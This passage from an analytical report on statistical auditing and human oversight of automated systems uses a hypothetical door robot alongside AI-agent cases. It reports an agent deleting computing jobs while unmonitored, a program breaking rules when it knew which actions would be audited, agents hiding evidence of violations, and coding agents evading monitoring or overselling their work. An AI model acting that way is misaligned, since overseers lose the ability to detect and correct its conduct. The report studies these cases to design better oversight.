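At a failure rate of 4 percent, the door robot has a $0.96^{50}$, or about 0.13, chance of making 50 good openings in a row. With $i=50$ and $f=0.05$, people therefore inspect 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.13), or about 29 percent, of its openings. At a failure rate of 20 percent, they inspect nearly all of them because a run of 50 good openings is very unlikely. Smaller values of $i$ reduce the inspection work for a good robot but let a bad one move to reduced inspection too easily.

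| Good openings in a row needed ($i$) | Share inspected at 4% failures | Share inspected at 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 33% |
| 20 | 11% | 82% |
| 50 | 29% | Nearly 100% |

Dodge's plan reacts faster than the earlier methods because a single failure found during sampling restarts full inspection. If the robot's success rate falls to 0.80 during the sampling phase, an inspector finds a bad opening after about 100 openings on average. By then, one day has passed and the robot has mishandled about 20 doors, compared with 100 for the CUSUM. With $i$ at 50, full inspection continues for practically as long as the fault lasts.

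This speed comes with false alarms. A robot that still fails at its accepted rate of 4 percent goes back to full inspection about every five days and stays there for an average of 168 openings. As a result, people review 29 openings a day instead of five, even though nothing is wrong. The plan is better suited to tasks where any failure deserves an investigation than to tasks where the supervisor accepts a few failures.

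In a factory, the inspector can replace each defective unit, so the plan also limits how many defects leave the line. With $i=50$ and $f=0.05$, the share of units that are defective and escape inspection peaks at about 3 percent, when the failure rate is near 5 percent. *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra, 1994) provides tables for choosing $i$ and $f$ to meet a chosen limit with the least inspection. The door robot gets the same protection only if a supervisor watches the inspected openings live and can step in.

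The formulas describe long runs and assume a constant failure rate within each run. Mayureesawan simulated production lines of 200 to 15,000 units and found that the formulas for CSP-1 were very good approximations from 2,000 units upward, which is 20 days of work for the door robot. A company that wants an unbiased failure rate from the plan's records has to weight each failure by the inverse of the chance of inspection, which is 1 during full inspection and 0.05 during sampling. Otherwise an opening in a bad period, when people inspect every opening, counts 20 times as much as one in a good period.

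### When audits give the wrong answer

An audit works only if the reviewer can still judge the outcome. If a robot opens the same door six times between inspections, a scratch on the frame doesn't show which opening caused it, so the reviewer may need video. Office work can leave better records, but reviewers have to look at enough of them. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first showed their AI judges only the beginning and end of long reports, a median of about 6 percent of the text. When the judges read 20 of the reports in full, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share judged free of internal contradictions fell from 90 to 5 percent.

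Sometimes an audit has no record to review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of the same name, describes how an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic. The agent was running outside the company's monitoring, and people noticed the deletions only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

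Nobody who can influence the result should know in advance which actions a person will review. Suppose the building staff see the audit list each morning and clear the way to the doors on it. The robot then mishandles 4 percent of the audited openings and 20 percent of the others. The weighted estimate is 4 percent on average, but the true failure rate is 19.2 percent.

Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, give the general formula. If $\mu_1$ is the failure rate among audited actions, $\mu_0$ is the rate among the others and $q$ is the chance of an audit, the estimate is too low by

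$$(1-q)(\mu_0-\mu_1).$$

More audits bring the estimate somewhat closer to the truth, but they also shrink its margin of error, so the company becomes more certain of a wrong number. In an extreme simulation by Zhu and colleagues, a program that knew about every audit in advance tried to break a rule in 79 percent of episodes, while the estimate from the audits was zero.

The safest approach is to select actions for audit at random after they are complete, when the system can no longer react to being selected. Zhu and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, because a privacy rule may forbid keeping the data a reviewer would need, or the action may change what the reviewer has to examine. Their experiments showed that an AI agent can behave differently when it sees an audit notice if hidden instructions tell it to, but they did not establish that a real agent would do this without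 being told.

Predictable audits and missing evidence are more serious problems when a system might try to avoid detection. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audits if the agent is gaming them, and randomizes which claims the auditor checks. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and then hide the evidence. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations, but the agents that still commit them hide them more thoroughly. Infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives, the agent can't learn beforehand what will be audited, and the penalty is large enough. This result is theoretical, but it supports keeping the logs where the agent can't change them.

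The door robot has no motive to hide anything, so drawing the sample late and using a good camera would satisfy most of these conditions. The estimate would still include only the failures that the reviewer recognizes, so if the reviewer misses half the failures, the estimate will be half as large as it should be.

### How companies sample the work of AI agents

AI companies already review large amounts of agent activity after the fact, but people mostly read what an automated monitor has flagged. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about monitoring their internal agents this way. At both companies, AI models read transcripts of completed work and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Zhu and colleagues note that random audits with weighted estimates are not yet the usual way to control the risks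 of AI agents.

Anthropic uses sampling to decide how much its monitors review. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the sampling rates for the monitor that receives both the request and the response.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Actions each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 4 |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
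| Everything else | 0.02%, not applied consistently | About 5,000 |

Stratified sampling sets the highest review rate for the actions that can do the most harm. But findings can't be weighted reliably if the rate is inconsistent, and a single finding in the group sampled least would change the estimate by thousands. A second filter then reduces the flagged cases to about 50 a week for people to read. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

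Human reviewers see only the cases the monitor flags, so their labels again cover a selective sample. Reviewing a small random sample of the other cases would show how much the monitor misses. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and the monitor flags 100, of which reviewers find 20 bad. They also review 100 of the 9,900 unflagged actions at random and find one bad. At that rate, 99 unflagged actions would be bad, so the estimated total is 119 and the monitor caught about 17 percent of them. With only one bad action in the random sample, the number missed could be between about three and 540. A random sample of 1,000 with ten bad actions would narrow the range to between 50 and 180.

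Companies usually test their monitors with synthetic attacks rather than random audits. Synthetic attacks are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. These tests measure how many known attacks a monitor catches, but not how many failures occur in real use. GovAI adds that the results mean little if the synthetic attacks don't resemble real ones. It recommends that companies also publish what share of their agents' output they monitor and how long they take to detect an attack.

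Tests on natural samples measure a checker's detection rate imprecisely because so few cases are bad. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a stream in which 2 percent of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead proposes a sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, which then needs reweighting to represent the whole stream.

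*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, where its automatic reviewer never saw them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven, only three of which led to a question for the user. In tests on synthetic cases, it rejected 90 percent of actions in which the agent had overstepped its task. A random audit would have to cover all 9,993 actions that went ahead, because neither the number of rejections nor the test result shows how many of those were bad. If people reviewed 300 of them at random and found no failures, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1 percent, or about 100 actions.

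One investigation at Anthropic included human review of a random sample. Contractors had written and rated conversations with the company's models while an internal setting turned off the biology filters and the log of what those filters would have flagged. Claude Sonnet 5 later searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read all 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the roughly 378 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in 30 transcripts is still consistent with a misuse rate of up to about 10 percent among the flagged red-teaming transcripts, and it doesn't establish a limit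 for the conversations that Claude didn't flag.

To find very rare incidents, a company has to search all its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Of the 481 million transcripts, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for closer review. A random sample small enough for people to read would almost certainly have missed the cases in which models reached the internet. But the search could find only what its automated checks recognized.

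Ordinary audits can catch more common problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to review 8,600 real transcripts from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its researchers' own coding agents. In SWE-chat, 1.9 percent of sessions contained severe evasion of monitoring and 1.8 percent contained severe overselling, in which the agent made its work look more successful than it was. A random audit of about 160 sessions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with severe evasion. To detect overselling, reviewers have to check the work itself, because a reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would record a success.

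## Scheduled and triggered check-ins

A company can also review the robot on set dates, such as the first of every month, or after particular events, such as a software update. Engineers have long planned checks like these for safety devices, which can fail without anyone noticing.

### Failures that stay hidden until a test

A shutdown valve at a chemical plant may stand open for years, because its only job is to close in an emergency. If it rusts in place, the plant runs as usual. Engineers call this a hidden failure and look for it with a *proof test*, in which they try to close the valve. A decline in the door robot's skill is hidden in the same way, since the doors still open and only a review shows that more of them get scratched.

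Suppose engineers test the valve every $T$ days, and it is equally likely to fail on any day. A failure can stay hidden for anywhere from almost no time, if it happens just before a test, to almost $T$ days, if it happens just after one. The average is $T/2$, or 15 days for monthly tests.

Random tests at the same rate take twice as long to find the failure. If every day has a 1 in 30 chance of a test, no matter when the last one was, the average wait from any day is 30 days. For gaps of length $G$ between tests, the general formula is

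$$\text{average hidden time}=\frac{E[G^2]}{2\,E[G]}.$$

The formula squares the gap because a longer gap is more likely to contain the failure and also leaves it hidden for longer. With equal gaps, the formula gives $T/2$. With fully random tests, $E[G^2]$ is $2T^2$, so the formula gives $T$. A compromise is to test on one randomly chosen day in each month. The gaps then vary from a day to almost two months, and the failure stays hidden for an average of $7T/12$, or 17.5 days.

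### When one test misses the failure

These averages assume that a single test always reveals the failure. That is reasonable for a valve that no longer closes, but a robot whose success rate has fallen to 0.80 still opens four doors out of five well. If each review has a probability $\beta$ of revealing the fall, the average time until discovery is

$$\frac{T}{2}+T\,\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the average number of reviews that miss the fall, times the delay each one adds. A supervisor who watches one opening a month has a $\beta$ of 0.2 and takes 135 days on average to notice the fall. A supervisor who judges 30 openings on the day of the review, and raises an alarm at four or more bad ones, has a $\beta$ of 0.88 and takes about 19 days. The robot mishandles about 380 doors in those 19 days.

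Holding the same review every six days takes as much work as auditing five openings a day. It finds the fall in just under four days on average, compared with five for the CUSUM, but produces nearly twice as many false alarms. Grouping the reviews therefore makes little difference to the robot. The number of openings people review and the time between reviews matter more.

Engineers in functional safety, the field that deals with such protective devices, use the time a fault can stay hidden to estimate the probability that a device will fail when needed. If a valve fails at a rate $\lambda$ and engineers test it every $T$ years, the chance that it is broken when an emergency comes is about $\lambda T/2$. For a valve that fails once in 100 years, this chance is about 0.005 with yearly tests and 0.0004 with monthly tests. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that operate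 rarely into four levels, each with a permitted range for this probability. Yearly tests put the valve in the range for the second level and monthly tests put it in the stricter range for the third, although each level has other requirements too.

The engineers also have to allow for faults that the test can't find. Suppose a yearly test can reveal 90 percent of the possible failures, and the other 10 percent stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The probability becomes

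$$0.9\times\frac{0.01\times 1}{2}+0.1\times\frac{0.01\times 10}{2}=0.0045+0.005=0.0095.$$

The few failures that the test can't reveal now contribute more than all the others together. More frequent tests would reduce only the 0.0045. Similarly, if a robot's reviews always take place in dry weather, a larger sample makes reviewers less likely to miss a fall by chance, but it doesn't help them find mistakes the robot makes only in the rain.

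### Why unpredictable timing can still help

Regular reviews are faster on average, but people can prepare for them. For example, a maintenance contractor can replace a gripper's worn pads the day before a review.

Regular reviews can also miss faults that follow a cycle in the robot's work. Suppose the robot scratches doors only on Fridays, when deliveries are heaviest, and a supervisor visits every Monday and reviews only that day's work. The supervisor will never find the fault. If every day instead has a 1 in 7 chance of a review, the supervisor still averages one visit a week, and the first Friday visit comes after about seven weeks on average.

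Holding the review on one random day each week would solve the problem with Fridays, but only part of the problem with the contractor. After a Tuesday review, everyone knows there won't be another until the following week.

Economists have studied this choice for firms and workers, who can change their behavior between inspections. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn the firm's true quality only through costly inspections. The regulator wants inspections to provide information and to motivate the firm to keep making an effort, since an inspection might expose poor quality. The paper compares schedules that keep the firm at full effort to find the best one.

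If the regulator mainly needs information, inspections should be periodic, because its knowledge goes out of date between inspections and equal gaps avoid the long waits that random timing sometimes produces. If incentives matter most, inspections should come at random with the same probability at every moment, so that the firm never has a period when it knows it won't be inspected.

In a simplified model, random reviews can be less frequent than regular ones and still deter neglect. Suppose a penalty $t$ months away deters the contractor with $e^{-0.1t}$ of its full force, because distant penalties matter less and today's neglect may no longer show by then. The contractor does proper maintenance as long as at least half the force remains. With regular reviews, deterrence is weakest just after each one, so the gap between reviews can be at most 6.9 months. With random reviews at a rate of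 $m$ a month, the average force is always $m/(m+0.1)$. This equals one half when $m$ is 0.1, or one review every 10 months on average.

Random timing thus requires about 30 percent fewer reviews to keep the contractor working. But an accidental fault stays hidden for 10 months on average, compared with about 3.5 months under the regular schedule.

A mixed plan can serve both purposes. In their 2018 working version, Varas and colleagues describe it as two lists of firms. The regulator leaves recently inspected firms alone, because another inspection so soon would reveal little, and inspects the others at random. Recently inspected firms still have a reason to make an effort, because poor quality can last until the next inspection.

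In other models, the best timing for inspections depends on the details of the work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and colleagues, 2023) models an employer who fires a worker if an inspection catches them shirking. Periodic inspections are best if effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that periodic inspections work best for an agent who can report a lapse voluntarily, with the cycle suspended while the agent has an open report of non-compliance.

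The door robot has no reputation to protect, so its owner needs reviews mainly for information. The owner should usually hold them at regular intervals, with enough variation to avoid lining up with recurring cycles. The case for random timing is stronger when a contractor, a software vendor or an agent that might game its audits can influence what the reviewer sees.

### Check-ins after an event

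A review can also follow an event that makes a change more likely. The table compares four possible triggers for the door robot.

| Trigger | What the review can find | What the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software or model update | Faults that arrive with a known release | Unannounced changes, wear |
| New building or new kind of door | Poor work in unfamiliar conditions | Changes to familiar doors |
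| Incident or complaint | The cause of damage that someone noticed | Damage that nobody reports |
| Modeled uncertainty above a limit | A decline after a long time without labels | Changes faster than the model assumes |

When the company knows about a change, a triggered review is much faster than random checks. Suppose an update lowers the robot's success rate to 0.80. With forced exploration at about 7 percent of doors, people would notice after 433 openings on average, about 87 of them bad. If someone supervised the first 30 openings after every update, they would see about six bad ones and could step in before any damage happened.

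The supervision workload depends on how often updates arrive. With one update a week, people supervise 30 of every 700 openings, or about 4 percent, and with one a day they supervise 30 percent.

For this to happen, the trigger has to lower the robot's level of autonomy. Basich and colleagues' gated exploration only adds levels, so the company needs a separate rule that removes unsupervised autonomy from the autonomy profile for the affected doors. The robot can then work under supervision until it has opened those doors successfully enough times to ask for the higher level again.

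The rule should also reduce the weight of the old record. With Beta(48,2), the estimate of 0.96 is already above the threshold of 0.90, so the robot could ask for its permission back immediately. If the company cuts the record to a fifth of its weight, giving Beta(9.6,0.4), the mean is still 0.96, but a single bad opening lowers it to 0.87, below the threshold.

Unlike other triggers, the uncertainty trigger needs no event to set it off. In the model where the true rate wanders, the company could require a review once the standard deviation of the estimate reaches 0.05. That takes about 17 days if the typical daily change is 0.01, and almost five years if it is 0.001. The formula uses no new data, so the company can calculate the review date in advance. The trigger is therefore a schedule, with an interval set by the guess about how fast the rate changes.

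Event triggers are poor at catching gradual change. If wear lowers the success rate by one percentage point a month, the rate falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in 16 months without any single event to trigger a review. Scheduled reviews can catch this decline, but only if reviewers compare the results with the original standard. If they compare each month with the one before, a sample of 30 openings will almost never show a one-point drop.

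A review after an update can also miss a problem if it covers the wrong situations. The Waymo release that caused the school-bus violations was a known update, but 30 ordinary trips would probably not have included a stopped school bus. Functional-safety engineers therefore analyze what a modification could affect before deciding which tests to repeat.

### Detectors that adjust how often they look

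Earlier results can also determine when the next review takes place. Dodge's plan did this by switching between inspecting a fraction of the units and inspecting all of them. Statisticians have since developed less drastic versions, called variable-sampling control charts, which sample less often while the evidence is good and more often when it gets worse.

Suppose people keep the door robot's CUSUM, but audit 3.5 percent of openings while its score is zero and 20 percent while it is above zero. When the robot works as well as it should, the score is zero for 25 of every 40 audits, on average. The average share of openings that people audit is then

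$$\frac{40}{25/0.035+15/0.20}\approx 5.1\%,$$

which is almost the same as before. The table shows what happens if the success rate falls to 0.80 while the score is zero.

| Audit rate | Audits a day before the fall | Days until the alarm | Bad openings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3.5% at zero, 20% above | About 5 | 2.7 | 54 |

The alarm still takes about 25 audits to trigger, but most of them now happen at the higher rate, so it comes sooner. False alarms stay at roughly one a year. The earlier alarm has almost no downside, provided someone is available for the extra audits at short notice.

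Checks at the lower rate still have to catch the first bad opening, which takes about 143 openings here. For rare failures, this first step causes most of the delay. If the company reduces the lower rate to zero because the robot has done well, the score stays at zero and the robot returns to feedback starvation.

Researchers disagree about whether checks should become rarer over time, mostly because they study different problems. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) presents an economic model, using the example of a medical board monitoring a physician. In that model, the best monitoring becomes less frequent but more informative as long as no bad news arrives. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (1992) is about finding the cheapest way to detect a failure using random checks whose rate never falls. A rate that rises with age makes more sense for a gripper, because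 it still wears out after years of good work.

### Utah's steps from full review to sampling

A trial in Utah combines many of these ideas. In January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic began using an AI system there to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax rules for such trials. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of review.

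| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

In the third phase, the company must also do a quarterly analysis of cases that the AI passed to a physician and a yearly review of the whole system. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the monthly sample as random and requires the company to demonstrate safety before each new phase.

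The original rule counted patients regardless of the drug. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one renewal per drug. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. This treats every group as a new area that needs its own evidence.

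The results so far come only from the first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, using the state's data, that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered this overly cautious in 31 percent of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that when a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, the share of recommended renewals accepted by at least one physician rose to 97 percent. It cautions that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

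About three months into the trial, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that the reported disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists physician agreement as a benchmark but doesn't set a pass mark for it. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's 91 percent would mean about 23 disagreements in 250 renewals.

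Even Legion's first limit is a fairly weak filter, because an AI with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent would pass it about 13 percent of the time. The second limit would almost certainly stop that AI.

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial and warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

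The board is concerned that a patient's condition may drift, which no review of the AI's software would detect. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed fixed appointments to address this for patients on riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would see a physician at about day 90 and have physician reviews twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone would have a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. The AI would also ask about bleeding before each refill of the blood thinners, and the case would go to a physician if any answer was worrying.

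Utah has a stronger trigger in its trials of AI systems that diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. Companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. Doctronic's three-phase agreement has no automatic return to an earlier phase after a severe adverse event or a software update, although the office can change or end the trial at any time. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after its approval with less scrutiny than it first received.

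Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so the sampled reviews had not begun. How quickly they detect a rise in errors will depend on the number of renewals. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month, physicians review 100 of them, and the share of wrong renewals rises from 1 to 3 percent. An alarm triggered by four or more wrong renewals in a month's sample would have a 35 percent chance of detecting the rise each month, and would take more than two months on average.

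## How reliable the supervisor's answer is

Forced exploration, random audits and scheduled check-ins all bring a person back to look at the robot's work. Most of the calculations for these methods assumed that this person recognizes every bad opening. But in a 2026 experiment with a coding agent, most people approved a command that they should have refused.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

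Anthropic ran the experiment before it made automated approval the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the experiment was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

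Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The task was artificial, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. They may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The exact percentages may not apply in other settings, but a modest bias would not eliminate a gap of 75 percentage points.

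The 97 percent approval rate for permission prompts in real use doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. If only one command in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of prompts. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

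Users reject whole plans at a higher rate, 39 percent, but some of them probably just want a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they detect problems. Plans may also be easier to judge, because a plan explains what Claude intends to do, while a prompt may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a setup script that looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reported incidents in that study, and automatic approval contributed to 80.

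Choosing in advance what to be asked about doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of users wrote rules for when an agent had to ask them. The agent still carried out 148 actions beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted.

Asking more often can make each answer less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends more actions to a person can be less safe, because reviewing routine actions uses up the attention needed to catch a dangerous one. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen 50 prompts caught less than a third as many dangerous commands as testers early in a session. A higher rate of forced exploration may therefore produce fewer useful labels than its formula predicts. Shorter review sessions might help, but Anthropic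 didn't test whether a break restores attention.

### How missed failures distort an audit

A reviewer's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of bad openings that they mark as bad. Their *specificity*, Sp, is the share of good openings that they mark as good. If the true failure rate is $d$, a random audit will on average report

$$d_{\text{obs}}=\text{Se}\cdot d+(1-\text{Sp})(1-d).$$

The first term is the failures the reviewer catches, and the second is the good openings the reviewer wrongly fails. The table uses the 13.6 percent sensitivity from the permission experiment only as an illustration, because the people in that experiment were reading commands, not inspecting door frames.

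| Reviewer | Reported rate if 4% of openings are bad | Reported rate if 20% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 4% | 20% |
| Catches 13.6% of bad openings, no false alarms | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Catches 13.6% and wrongly fails 2% of good openings | 2.5% | 4.3% |

Suppose a worn gripper raises the door robot's failure rate from 4 to 20 percent. If this reviewer never marks a good opening as bad, the reported failure rate would be 2.7 percent. That is lower than the original 4 percent, so the audits would raise the robot's competence estimate. A review of 30 openings that triggers an alarm at four or more failures would detect the decline 88 percent of the time with a perfect reviewer, but about 1 percent of the time with this one.

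If the company knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$d=\frac{d_{\text{obs}}+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. For the second reviewer in the table, the correction divides 2.7 percent by 0.136 and recovers the true 20 percent. The division also magnifies chance variation. After 500 audits, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with a perfect reviewer and 10.5 with this one. This reviewer would need about nine times as many audits to match the perfect reviewer's precision.

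The correction becomes unstable as Se + Sp approaches 1. At exactly 1, the reviewer fails good and bad openings equally often, so the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Close to 1, small errors in the assumed figures cause large errors in the result. If the company overlooks the 2 percent false-alarm rate in the last row of the table, it will calculate an 18 percent failure rate for a robot whose true rate is 4 percent.

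In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent. The corrected rate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 32 uninfected people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and the formula gave impossible negative values for three of the four rates corrected with it.

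Edwards and colleagues also stress that the sensitivity and specificity must apply to the cases in the study. For an audit, this means they must reflect the reviewer's current performance. If fatigue lowers the reviewer's sensitivity from 13.6 to 5 percent, a true failure rate of 20 percent appears as 1 percent. Correcting it with the old sensitivity gives 7.4 percent, so the robot seems to have improved even though only the reviewer has changed.

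### Why people miss rare failures

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes a result from Wolfe and colleagues, who had people search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent. Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

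*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but showed no clear loss in their ability to tell targets from other items. Experts had no reliable advantage over novices. The smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat too high.

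Telling people after every image whether they were right made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of answering "absent".

Looking for scratches on a door frame is a visual search, so these findings probably apply to the door robot's supervisor. Reading commands is a different task, and the effect there may be larger or smaller. When the robot rarely fails, people have more trouble noticing the failures that remain. A sensitivity measured early in training, when bad openings were common, will probably overestimate the supervisor's sensitivity in later audits.

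### Adding failures that the company knows about

Airports make threats less rare for screeners through threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat is then told it was a test. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require this, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

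Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for letters (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). In one experiment with 32 participants, inserted targets raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, people searched for two kinds of target but only one kind was inserted, and they got no better at finding the other. Inserting pictures of scratched frames would therefore help a reviewer find scratches, but it probably wouldn't help them notice a startled passer-by.

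The door robot's reviewer audits five openings a day, or 35 a week, of which 1.4 are bad on average. Adding five pictures of damaged doors to those 35 cases would raise the share of bad cases from 4 to 16 percent.

More insertions can also make reviewers too suspicious. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent and compared single readers with pairs of independent readers. In their more realistic experiment, the single readers found more targets, but their false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and they were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only four of every 100 openings by the door robot were bad, but a reviewer with that false-alarm rate would fail about 19 good ones.

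Inserted cases also provide the figures for the correction formula. If the reviewer spots 60 of 100 inserted damaged doors, their sensitivity is about 0.60, plus or minus 10 percentage points. This estimate holds if the inserted damage is as hard to see as real damage. The company has to leave the inserted cases out when it calculates the robot's failure rate.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers at AI companies. Less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and no company has published such a test of those reviewers. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stood in for ordinary users, so their results don't show how well dedicated safety reviewers perform.

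### Second opinions

A reviewer who sees the system's own verdict first may simply accept it. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. In the assisted exchanges, an AI detector gave its assessment before the student did. When the detector reported a failure, the student chose the same failure category 96 percent of the time. Students rated 43 percent of the assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14 percent of the unassisted ones.

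Some of that agreement may be because the detector was right. The students also had two other AI tools and provoked more real failures with AI help than without it, so the study doesn't isolate the detector's influence. More direct evidence comes from a 2020 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the system's, which takes little effort and also makes later disagreements visible.

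A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. If each has sensitivity Se and they make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them notices a failure is

$$1-(1-\text{Se})^2.$$

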